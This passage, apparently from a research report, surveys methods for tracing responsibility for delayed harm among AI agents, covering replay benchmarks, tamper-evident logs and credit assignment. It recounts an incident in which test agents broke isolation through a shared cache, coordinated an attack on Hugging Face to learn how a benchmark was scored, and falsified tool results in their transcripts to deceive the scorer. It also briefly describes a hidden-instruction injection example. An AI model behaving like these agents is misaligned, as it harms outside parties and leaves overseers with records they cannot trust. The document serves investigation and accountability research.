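The decisive-step test is also hard to apply by reading the log. As *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* points out, annotators have no perfect replacement for the suspect action and cannot rerun the rest of the task, so they have to imagine both the replacement and the result.

People agree much more on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures in a software engineering benchmark into categories, and their agreement was 0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An investigator may therefore be able to tell reliably whether the agent or the task was at fault, even when the exact step is disputed.

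In and colleagues conclude that models score poorly largely because benchmarks accept only one correct answer. They instead ask a judge three times, rank the steps by how often it names them, and compare that ranking with the engineers' votes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs, against 0.31 for random guessing, and 0.44 on longer ones, against 0.13. Combinations of models from different developers scored higher.

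They are partly right, but ambiguity does not seem to explain the whole shortfall. If LongRCA's annotators agreed only when both were right, and their mistakes were independent, each would have been right about 63% of the time, since $0.63^2 \approx 0.40$. This rough estimate is far above the 24.1% that the best method achieved.

### Harm after a successful run

In all these benchmarks, the judge is told that the run failed. A's run succeeded, so a judge that read A's log on the same day would have had no failure to explain. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) mixed ten successful runs in with the failed ones as decoys. Judges based on GPT-6 reported a mistake in 46 of the 47 failed runs, but also in eight of the ten successful ones. Some of those eight reports may have identified real mistakes that did not stop the run from succeeding. Even so, a company that used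 such a judge to look for hazards in ordinary logs would have to check a great many reports.

After the loss, the judge would know what to explain, but A's early action is the kind that judges find hardest to identify. In one of the TraceElephant systems, judges found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Their performance showed no such decline in the other two systems. Xia and colleagues found that judges often wrongly blame agents that retrieve information or check results late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. In the backup example, a judge making this error would blame B.

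*ATBench* (2026) comes closer to the problem because its unsafe runs include hazards with delayed triggers. However, all its runs are synthetic, and each has only one main label for the type of failure, which can miss joint causes. Human annotators agreed on that label 67.3% of the time.

An investigator of the lost database would have an advantage over the judges in these tests, because the loss itself shows which safeguard was missing. The investigator could search every agent's log for commands that changed the backup job, and then for whoever received the alert, without reading weeks of logs in order. That would lead to A and C quickly, provided the company had kept those logs and they were accurate.

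## What does re-running the agent from an earlier point show?

A judge that only reads a log has to imagine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual replay* finds out by running the agent again from an earlier point with one thing changed. A survey by Liu and Li (2026), *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, ranks it as the strongest kind of evidence that a step contributed to an outcome. The procedure has four steps:

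1. Restore the agent and its environment to their state just before a chosen step.
2. Replace the action at that step, or change whatever else the investigator wants to test.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end several times, since a language model may choose differently each time.
4. Do the same without the change, and compare how often the two sets of runs end badly.

The last step matters because a second attempt can turn out differently by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-ran 536 failed multi-agent runs from the beginning with nothing changed, and the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. When they replayed the recorded responses up to a chosen point and then let the agents continue, the figure rose to 81%. Most of the re-runs that didn't repeat the original failure must have failed in new ways, because up to three fresh attempts solved at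 most 6.9% of the tasks.

### Redrawing a decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model and offers five kinds of change. An investigator can redraw an action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history, or switch to another model from that point on. Attribution relies on redrawing actions. If redrawing an action often prevents the bad outcome, the outcome was sensitive to that action or to something after it.

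Re-running from a step also redraws every later decision, so a better outcome may be due to that step or to something after it. Suppose that on a re-run A would leave the backup on 30% of the time, C would answer the alert 20% of the time and B would spare the volume 10% of the time, all independently. Redrawing B's decision saves the data in 10% of runs. Redrawing C's saves them in 28%, because B also gets another chance, and redrawing A's saves them in about 50%. But if A had listed some files just before switching off the backup, redrawing that harmless step would also save the data in about 50% of runs.

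Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In one of Shah's examples, a customer-service agent reads a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey and then issues the refund. The point of commitment is the decision, since the refund follows from it mechanically. In the backup example, the point of commitment is B's deletion, whereas the decisive step is A's action because it is the earliest.

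The answer also depends on how variable each agent is. If B always deletes the volume when told to clean up, re-running B's decision never saves the data, and the point of commitment moves back to C. B's deletion is still a but-for cause, which the investigator could show by forcing B to leave the volume alone. Even if B spares the volume 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that it deletes the volume in all of five re-runs.

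When a failure requires two steps to go wrong together, Shah estimates Shapley values by keeping some steps at their recorded actions and resampling the rest. In an artificial model with two such steps and one irrelevant step, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one. They summed to 0.909, against an exact value of 0.91. This confirms the arithmetic, but Shah validated the method only on artificial models.

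### Correcting a step

Redrawing shows what an agent might have done, while a correction shows whether a better action would have helped. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose $K = 3$ corrected versions of each step $s_i$ in a failed run $\tau$. The step's *Causal Responsibility Score* is

$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,\ldots,K\}} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\mathcal{V}\bigl(y(\tau[i \leftarrow s_i'^{(k)}]),\, x\bigr) = 1\right].$$

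Here $\tau[i \leftarrow s_i'^{(k)}]$ is the run with the $k$-th correction in place and the later steps re-run, $y$ is its output, and $\mathcal{V}$ equals 1 if that output solves task $x$. The score is 1 if any of the three corrections leads to a solution and 0 otherwise. If several succeed, the method keeps the smallest edit. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

The score does not control for luck. If a run would recover on its own a quarter of the time, an irrelevant step has a 58% chance of scoring 1 after three attempts. For the two benchmarks that involve web searches, a language model predicts the outcome and nothing is re-executed. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of these and estimated the precision at 91% and 86%. The model that proposed corrections could also see the right answer, and hiding it lowered the result by 21 percentage points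 on one of the two benchmarks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use corrections to produce training labels. A model that knows the right answer corrects each step in turn, starting with the first, and re-simulates the rest of the run each time until the run succeeds. The decisive step is the first one whose correction makes the run succeed. They also created failures by corrupting successful runs, which brought the total to over 2,000 labelled runs, and trained a small model to find the decisive step from the log alone. On the joined records of the backup example, this search would stop at A without testing B or C.

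Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, treat a diagnosis from the log as a hypothesis to test. Their system edits a coordinating agent's plan or message, then runs the task three times from a saved checkpoint. The edited runs succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on research and web tasks, and 49% of the time on mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues consider a hypothesis validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and refuted if the agents follow the edit but make little or no progress. On the research and web tasks, between 29% and 67% of hypotheses were inconclusive, often because an agent could not do what the edit required. For example, one agent was instructed to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so. Because a repair can fail for reasons like this, its failure is weak evidence that the suspected step was harmless.

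### ReplayRCA and the control for luck

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a benchmark around the comparison that the Causal Responsibility Score lacks. Agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and email customers. A program checks the final state of the shop. The environment is deterministic, and before every test the software replays the recorded actions and confirms that each returns exactly its original result.

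The benchmark contains 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the task and rarely recovered when restarted. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run, knows that it failed but not why, and names one step $t$ and one replacement action $a'$. It cannot send the agent any advice. The agent then continues alone five times with the replacement, and five times with its own original action $a_t$. Write $S(a)$ for the share of the five continuations that succeed after action $a$ at that step. The *causal repair* is then

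$$R = S(a') - S(a_t).$$

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven diagnosers replaced it with a better one. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email, so the causal repair was 80 points. Another diagnoser changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of the continuations succeeded with the new amount, compared with three in five with the original, so the causal repair was −60 points.

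The control matters because replaying the agent's own action from a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time, which would look like skill if it were not subtracted. Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair of the 13 diagnosers, at 51.3 points (95% confidence interval: 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. No difference between any two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to 47.4 when it could reason for longer, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best.

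A repair can succeed without being made where the failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can work. Canale and Soulis accept either answer, which is sensible for an operator who wants to know what would fix the run. In the backup example, a diagnoser could score equally well by changing what A, B or C did, so the score doesn't help divide responsibility among them.

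The benchmark also tests models as live supervisors, which can replace one action during a run without knowing how it will end. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the failing runs was 45.2 points as a diagnoser and 30.6 as a supervisor. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between them. A supervisor can step in only before an irreversible action or when the agent declares its task complete. It could therefore step in before B's deletion, but it could not stop A from switching off the backup. It could reverse that change only when A reported that it had finished.

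### Changing B's notes or changing the server

B's choice depended on what B had read, but the loss also depended on whether a backup existed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp insist on separating the history an agent sees from the state of its environment, because changing each one tests something different.

Suppose an investigator restores B and the server to the moment before the deletion. In one experiment, the investigator adds a line to B's notes correctly saying that the backup is off, and leaves the server unchanged. This estimates the *controlled direct effect* of the information, or how much the warning would have changed the outcome on a server with no backup. In another, the investigator puts a usable backup on the server and leaves B's notes unchanged. This estimates the effect of the backup, given what B had read.

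If B deletes the volume in 90% of runs with its original notes and in 20% with the warning, the chance of losing the data is:

| | Original notes | Notes say the backup is off |
|---|---|---|
| No backup on the server | 90% | 20% |
| Usable backup on the server | 0% | 0% |

The warning reduces the chance of loss by 70 percentage points, and the backup reduces it by 90. With the backup restored, B still deletes the volume in 90% of runs, so this experiment shows the value of a backup but not that B would behave better. The two effects add up to more than 90 points because either change alone can prevent the loss.

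Neither experiment measures the *total effect* of A's action, which also freed disk space, set off an alert and may have changed what other agents did for weeks. To measure that, the investigator must rerun everything from before A acted, or change both B's history and the server to match what would have happened without A's action. Changing only one can create a situation that would not arise in practice. If the investigator edits the record to show that A left the backup on, but the backup is still off, B's behaviour is a poor guide to what B would have done if A had left it on.

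*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) edits only the conversation history. It changes one of a model's past replies and then replays the user's later messages as recorded, although a real user might have answered the new reply differently. ChainSWE instead changes the environment, comparing clean code with inherited code. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the history and the environment together, so an agent that notices a mistake can go back and try again.

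Small details of an edit to an agent's history, such as who a claim seems to come from, can change how the agent responds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as a model's own earlier reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims were not presented as their own reasoning. B might likewise react differently to a warning from A than to the same words in its own notes.

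Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should support the claim with an executed counterfactual. This means running the same agent from the same restored state, changing only the supposed cause in its history. Finished transcripts are not enough because something that often appears in failed runs, such as an outdated note, may merely accompany the real cause. They would also accept a less demanding method if it had been validated against such experiments. This is a reasonable standard for a claim about cause, though they have not yet applied it to an agent.

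### Checking the restored state

This kind of experiment must also restore the earlier state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to report a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which restored runs match a reference run without any changes. They tested 24 states of a benchmark environment in which tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

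Each snapshot's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its data, matched that of the original state, which normally means the data are identical. But the restored run diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Software takes its "random" numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the snapshots had not recorded the live run's position in it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 states matched.

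Two obvious checks, comparing copies restored from the same snapshot and comparing final grades, would have missed the problem. The five copies always agreed because they all started from the same wrong position. The grades never differed because the script retried each failed tool until it worked.

An investigator who wants to know how often B would delete the volume can ignore such a divergence and use different random numbers, as long as each kind of bad luck is as likely as it was in the real run. But to learn whether this particular loss would have happened, the investigator needs the same luck as in the real run.

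Other hidden differences can affect later actions. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every action raised the number to 68. Most of the mismatches this removed were only differences in the printed expiry times of login tokens, but in four runs the database contents differed even though the output and test results were identical.

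Liu and Lu also examined a run whose two reconstructions passed all the checks. They added a short program that logged out and then tried to use a login token from earlier in the run. The token still worked in one reconstruction but not in the other. A restored server could likewise look correct for weeks and then behave differently when a later action depends on a detail that nobody compared.

### Where replay falls short

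Many agents use models hosted on a provider's servers, and these models don't always give the same answer to the same request. Shah notes that answers can vary even at the least random setting, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests to one hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four answers matched, though four is a very small sample. All 34 answers matched on a system they controlled. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn A's model by the time anyone investigates the loss. Investigators can still use repeated runs to estimate how often an outcome occurs, but that generally doesn't settle what would have happened in one particular case.

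Outside systems are harder to restore than a test environment. Luan and colleagues guarantee their replays only if someone has reset, isolated or restored every relevant outside system. An investigator cannot unsend an email, and a storage provider may be unable to bring back a deleted volume. Recorded responses can stand in for a service only until the changed run makes a request that the original never made.

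Replay takes a lot of computation when the delay is long. Testing every step of a $T$-step run with $K$ continuations per step means running about $KT^2/2$ steps. With $K = 5$, that is about 11,000 steps for a 66-step run and 250 million for a 10,000-step run on a shared server, not counting the controls. An investigator can avoid most of this computation by testing only the few actions that changed the backup job or could have restored it.

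Rare triggers increase the computation needed, even when there is only one action to test. Suppose the investigator restarts from A's action and the chance that somebody later destroys the data is 1%. The investigator would need about 300 continuations, each covering several weeks of work by every agent on the server, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. Starting just before B's deletion takes far less computation, but it doesn't show how likely such a deletion was when A acted.

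Changing one step at a time can miss redundant causes, just as the but-for test does. If A2 had also disconnected the backup store, A and A2 could each receive a Causal Responsibility Score of 0 while B received a 1. ReplayRCA contains similar cases, since it has 5 failures out of 62 that no diagnoser repaired, and causal repair averaged only 13.4 points where the checker found three or more kinds of error. Correcting two steps at once would identify A and A2 as causes, but even a 66-step run has 2,145 pairs of steps to try.

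## What if the log is incomplete or false?

An investigator who reads a log, or uses it to restart an agent, may reach wrong conclusions if the log is incomplete or false. Logs lose entries when software crashes and miss anything that happens outside the channels they cover, and an agent with enough access can write false entries. Investigators ran into all three problems after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California later sued over the attack.

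### Isolated agents that found one another

The most detailed public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw could not produce the string, so many agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible as set.

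OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, which kept a shared cache. One agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there and left a request for help, which others found and answered. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the cache, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them hoped to learn how the benchmark was scored. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the string, but OpenAI ran no such check.

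The cache was a persistent environment because messages stayed after the agents that wrote them had stopped. Agents launched on 10 and 11 July could read what others had left on 8 July. OpenAI had replaced the whole store on 6 July, which erased an earlier set of messages, but new agents were leaving messages again within two days because the replacement hadn't removed their ability to do so.

It is hard to say which agents caused the attack. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the main message board, then gave hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 trajectories at random and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. That share also measures the coordinator's reach, not its effect on the attack, which other agents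 led. The board's founder may not be a but-for cause either, since a smaller board had already been running for five hours. Hundreds of agents were trying similar things, so removing any one of them would probably have changed little, and most would have a low degree of responsibility. OpenAI's decision to let them all share one cache is a much better candidate for a but-for cause.

There was also an omission like C's, on a larger scale. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Unless somebody had given these agents a duty to report, they are more like the accountant than like C.

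### Tracing messages to their writers

The investigators compared a copy of the message board with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript stopped too early or a system reset had wiped part of it. It could not trace the last message at all.

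Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The 90% figure is plausible but imprecise, since a sample of 100 is compatible with a share of exact matches from about 86% to 97%. It is also consistent with a separate estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity.

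An earlier draft of the investigators' report relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the activity. The investigators then received a larger set, and only then learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

The comparison cannot reveal messages that never reached the board, and agents also communicated through other parts of the software store and through outside services. The investigators think this was a small minority of the traffic. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but cannot rule it out.

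They also had to estimate when things happened, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. They found moments when an agent had seen a clock and estimated the times in between. In tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two actions and make an agent that copied an idea look like the idea's source.

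### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool results, where the result shown is not what the command produced. Judging by their recorded reasoning, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not a human investigator. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognize. The true share is probably higher, because their automated search missed several cases they already knew about, including one by the board's founder.

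A thorough falsification might leave no trace. The investigators argue that if any agent had managed one, they would have expected to see some less thorough attempts as well, and they saw none. This is reasonable evidence, though it assumes that agents would improve gradually and that their failures would remain on record.

In the backup example, suppose C's transcript contained a false result showing that the backup job was running. Anyone who read only that transcript would excuse C for ignoring the alert. To discover the truth, an investigator would need a record that C could not change, such as the storage system's list of completed backups.

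Anyone could post on the message board under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Nineteen agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### The limits of the investigation

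Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read them all. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Nearly all the other agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analyzing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies from Sol but are not confident that they would have caught them. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

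The scope was also narrow. OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out OpenAI's safeguards, the later compromise of its own systems and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting.

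METR itself had proposed going further, by letting outside researchers run the models involved, search the training data and look for the training runs that had reinforced the behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). By that standard, the investigation established much of what the agents did but little about why they were disposed to do it. But the proposal also allowed for narrower first investigations to establish basic facts quickly.

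The most serious gap for attribution is that the investigators could not run the unreleased model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They therefore could not use counterfactual replay to test whether the attack would have happened without the coordinator, or with only solvable tasks.

### Signed messages and a sealed record

A company can prepare for such disputes by keeping a log that nobody can change without being noticed. Computer scientists have built logs of this kind for decades. PeerReview, a system from 2007, has each computer sign its messages and compares the computer's behavior with what a correct copy of the program would have done. That comparison doesn't work for a language model, because there is no correct copy to compare it with.

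Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine a log of this kind with a method for dividing responsibility. They designed it for fleets of machines that take orders from language models, but it could apply to software agents too. Every message has the form

$$m = (a, \pi, C, \varphi, \sigma),$$

where $a$ is the author, $\pi$ the content, $C$ a list of the earlier messages that the author is acting on, $\varphi$ the effect that the author says the message will have, and $\sigma$ the author's signature. After an incident, Audita works as follows:

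1. It checks the record. At regular intervals the system has computed a short fingerprint of all the new messages, linked it to the previous fingerprint and given copies to several parties. Any later change to a message would make the fingerprints disagree. Audita sets aside messages that fail the checks and lists those that are missing.
2. It follows the citations back from the harm and keeps only the commands whose intended effects really occurred and contributed to it. A command that a safety lock blocked drops out here.
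3. It finds the actual causes among the remaining messages, using Halpern's 2015 definition. It also considers omissions, provided that somebody has registered the duty to act.
4. It re-runs the incident without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.
5. It gives a verdict on each party under four headings from the law of negligence: whether the party had a duty, whether it breached the duty, whether it was a cause, and how much harm resulted.

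If a cause consists of events $X$ with other events $W$ held fixed, each member of $X$ gets the grade

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|},$$

and each party receives its highest grade. In simple cases this matches the usual degree of responsibility, so A and A2, which disconnected the backup store, again get 1/2 each.

When evidence is missing, Audita gives a wider range of possible answers and reports the gap. If somebody deleted A2's message from a sealed record, Audita would report that a message by A2 was missing. It would give A's degree as between 1/2 and 1, because A might have been the only one to stop the backups.

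A signature proves who wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true or that its author meant well. A hostile agent could wait for C's routine status report and delete the volume only if the report arrives. C's harmless report would then be a but-for cause of the loss. Du and Chen tested attacks of this general kind in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent party had a degree of responsibility of 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had breached no duty.

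### How accurate are the verdicts?

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems, with faults added deliberately. They measured error as the distance between the degrees of responsibility that a method reported and the true ones:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Correcting one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
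| Audita without its duty rules | 0.408 |
| Audita, given the right answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, not given the right answers | 0.159 |

The difference between the last two rows is well within the variation between test sets. Audita's lead over the judge is more important, but the test favored Audita. The "true" degrees come from the same Chockler–Halpern calculus that Audita uses, combined with the same kind of duty rules. The test therefore shows that Audita applies its own standard accurately, but not that a court or an engineer would accept that standard. The judge also had to name a single culprit, while in 138 of the 145 failures the ground truth divided responsibility between an agent that made an error and the agent that was supposed to combine the answers properly. Shapley values came much closer to Audita's performance than the judge did, and beat Audita on the weakest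 of three models.

Their second test is CulpaBench, a set of simulated factory incidents based partly on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on any of the benchmark's main incident types. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ground truth again follows the same calculus as Audita, although separate code computes it. The more useful result is that Audita blamed nobody in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, while language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. Companies that use such judges to investigate accidents may therefore assign blame where there is none.

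When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the verdict was against an innocent party in all 450 trials. In the signed version, the forgeries failed the signature checks and the verdict did not change.

The verdicts depend heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen changed only the duty standard, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the backup example, A is culpable only if the company has a rule against disabling backups, though A is a cause either way. The company that writes the rules may have an interest in the verdict.

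Computing time is another limit. A case with 14 interacting messages took about a minute, and each additional message doubled the time. At that rate, 30 messages would take about 47 days.

### Hazards that pass through shared state

Audita has a more basic weakness in persistent environments. It assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, but a hazard in a file or setting reaches other agents without such a message.

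Suppose A, B and C had all used Audita. The record would contain A's command to switch off the backup job, signed and sealed. But B's command to delete the volume would cite only the request to clean up, so the citations would miss A for the same reason that CHIEF's data links do, and Audita would clear A. It could still find C, but only if the company had registered C's duty to answer the alert.

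Du and Chen stated this assumption and measured what happens when it fails. When 31% of the coordination was moved outside the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but wrongly blamed no one in 1,200 trials. On a shared server, the missing part could be much larger and would consist mainly of enabling actions. If the company uses the findings to divide the bill, leaving out A would also raise the Shapley shares of B and C from a third each to a half each.

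Requiring agents to cite every file and setting they read would not help in this case, because B never read the setting, though it would help in some others. The link between the setting and the deletion has to come from the environment. The company could define the harm as a deletion when no copy existed, and trace the missing copies to the last change to the backup job. Audita lets the operator define the harm freely, so this might work without changing its design, though Du and Chen have not tested it. The company would also need a reliable record of every change to its settings, including changes by people and ordinary software.

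In the OpenAI incident, too, a perfect record of the approved channels would have shown 1,200 agents apparently working alone. The evidence that they had influenced one another came largely from the cache, which nobody had designed as a log.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Sometimes the victim does not know whose agent did the damage. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problems to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see the intruder's actions and OpenAI had the transcripts, but neither company could immediately connect the actions to the transcripts.

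*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to an account when the agent uses a model hosted by a vendor. An authorized investigator puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference number on a web page. The agent passes the text to its model, so the marker appears in the vendor's logs. The investigator then asks the vendor to search the logs from a short period for the marker and identify the account.

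An exact string works almost perfectly if it reaches the model unchanged. An operator trying to avoid detection can rewrite incoming text, so Chocron and colleagues also tested combinations of less obvious features, such as topic and style. When operators didn't try to evade detection, these combinations identified 96% to 97% of marked sessions, but they also matched 1.5% to 10.6% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 other conversations were active, even the lowest rate would produce about 150 false matches. A stricter setting would reduce that to about 20 but would find only 79% of the marked conversations. A match is therefore a reason to investigate an account, not proof of who owns the agent. When operators knew the possible features and rewrote them, detection in conversations fell from 96% to 19% at the original setting.

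Delayed harm makes this harder, because by the time anyone notices the loss, A has finished and will not read a new marker. But any text that A read at the time can serve as a marker if it is unusual enough. If the backup job had a unique name and the server recorded when somebody switched it off, a vendor could search its logs for that name around that time. This works only if the vendor still has the logs, and it does not help with models that operators run on their own computers.

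### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Du and Chen describe this obligation as already in force, but the EU has postponed it. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the main duties for high-risk systems in eight listed areas to 2 December 2027. For other high-risk systems, the date is August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

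Even after the logging duties take effect, they will probably not cover agents A, B and C, because ordinary server maintenance is not normally a high-risk use. For systems they do cover, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. If a backup has been off for longer than that, the only record of who switched it off could already have been deleted.

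## How does reinforcement learning credit an action whose harm comes later?

A developer can change how agents behave by training them on the consequences of their actions, while finding out which agent switched off a backup does not stop the next one from doing the same. This training requires credit assignment, which means working out how much each action contributed to later outcomes. That is difficult when A gains 1 immediately and the company's loss of 100 comes weeks later.

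Researchers developed the methods in this section for a single learner whose episode contains both the action and its consequences. To apply them here, we assume that one episode runs from A's decision to the loss, and we treat B and C as part of A's environment.

### Returns, values and discounting

Let $r_t$ be the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The *return* from that step is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

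where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two *value functions* give the average return under a policy $\pi$. One starts from a state, and the other from a state and a first action:

$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a].$$

The difference $q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$ is the action's *advantage*, or how much better the action is than what the policy usually does in that state. Many training methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

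With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a certain loss of 100 counts as $100 \times 0.99^{200} \approx 13.4$ if it comes after 200 steps, which is still much more than A's gain of 1. After 1,000 steps it counts as only 0.004. In general, if the loss is $L$, its probability is $p$ and the immediate gain is $g$, the two balance at a delay of

$$k^* = \frac{\ln(pL/g)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

If a loss of 100 is certain, the limit is about 458 steps. If the loss comes later than that, A gets a higher return by switching off the backup. If there is a 10% chance that someone deletes the volume, the limit falls to about 229 steps. A step is one action on the server, so 458 steps might pass within a day on a busy server.

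Developers discount mainly because distant rewards are noisy. Few people would say that losing a customer database matters 25,000 times less because it happens 1,000 steps later. *Would I have gotten that reward?*, by Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, describes discounting as a rule of thumb that credits past actions by how recent they were, which makes training less noisy but suppresses long-term effects exponentially. A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the limit for a loss that is certain to happen to about 4,600 steps, but it would also let in more of that noise.

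### Temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces

An agent could learn values by waiting for each episode to end and averaging the returns, which is the *Monte Carlo* method. *Temporal-difference learning* instead updates its estimates at every step. It compares the current estimate with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t), \qquad v(s_t) \leftarrow v(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

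Here $\delta_t$ is the *temporal-difference error* and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. In the method's simplest form, the first run that ends in a loss lowers the value of the last state before the loss, the next such run lowers the value of the state before that, and so on. If the loss comes 200 steps after A's action, the estimate for that action doesn't change until about 200 such runs have passed. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

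More runs don't help if the states between A's action and B's deletion look the same whether or not the backup is running. Suppose A switches off the backup in half of its runs and B always deletes the volume. Ignoring discounting, the state after A's action then has an estimated value of about −50 whether the backup is on or off. Switching it off also earns A a reward of 1, so A learns to do so.

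*Eligibility traces* speed up learning by letting one error update many earlier states. Each state has a trace that rises by 1 when the agent visits it and then shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step:

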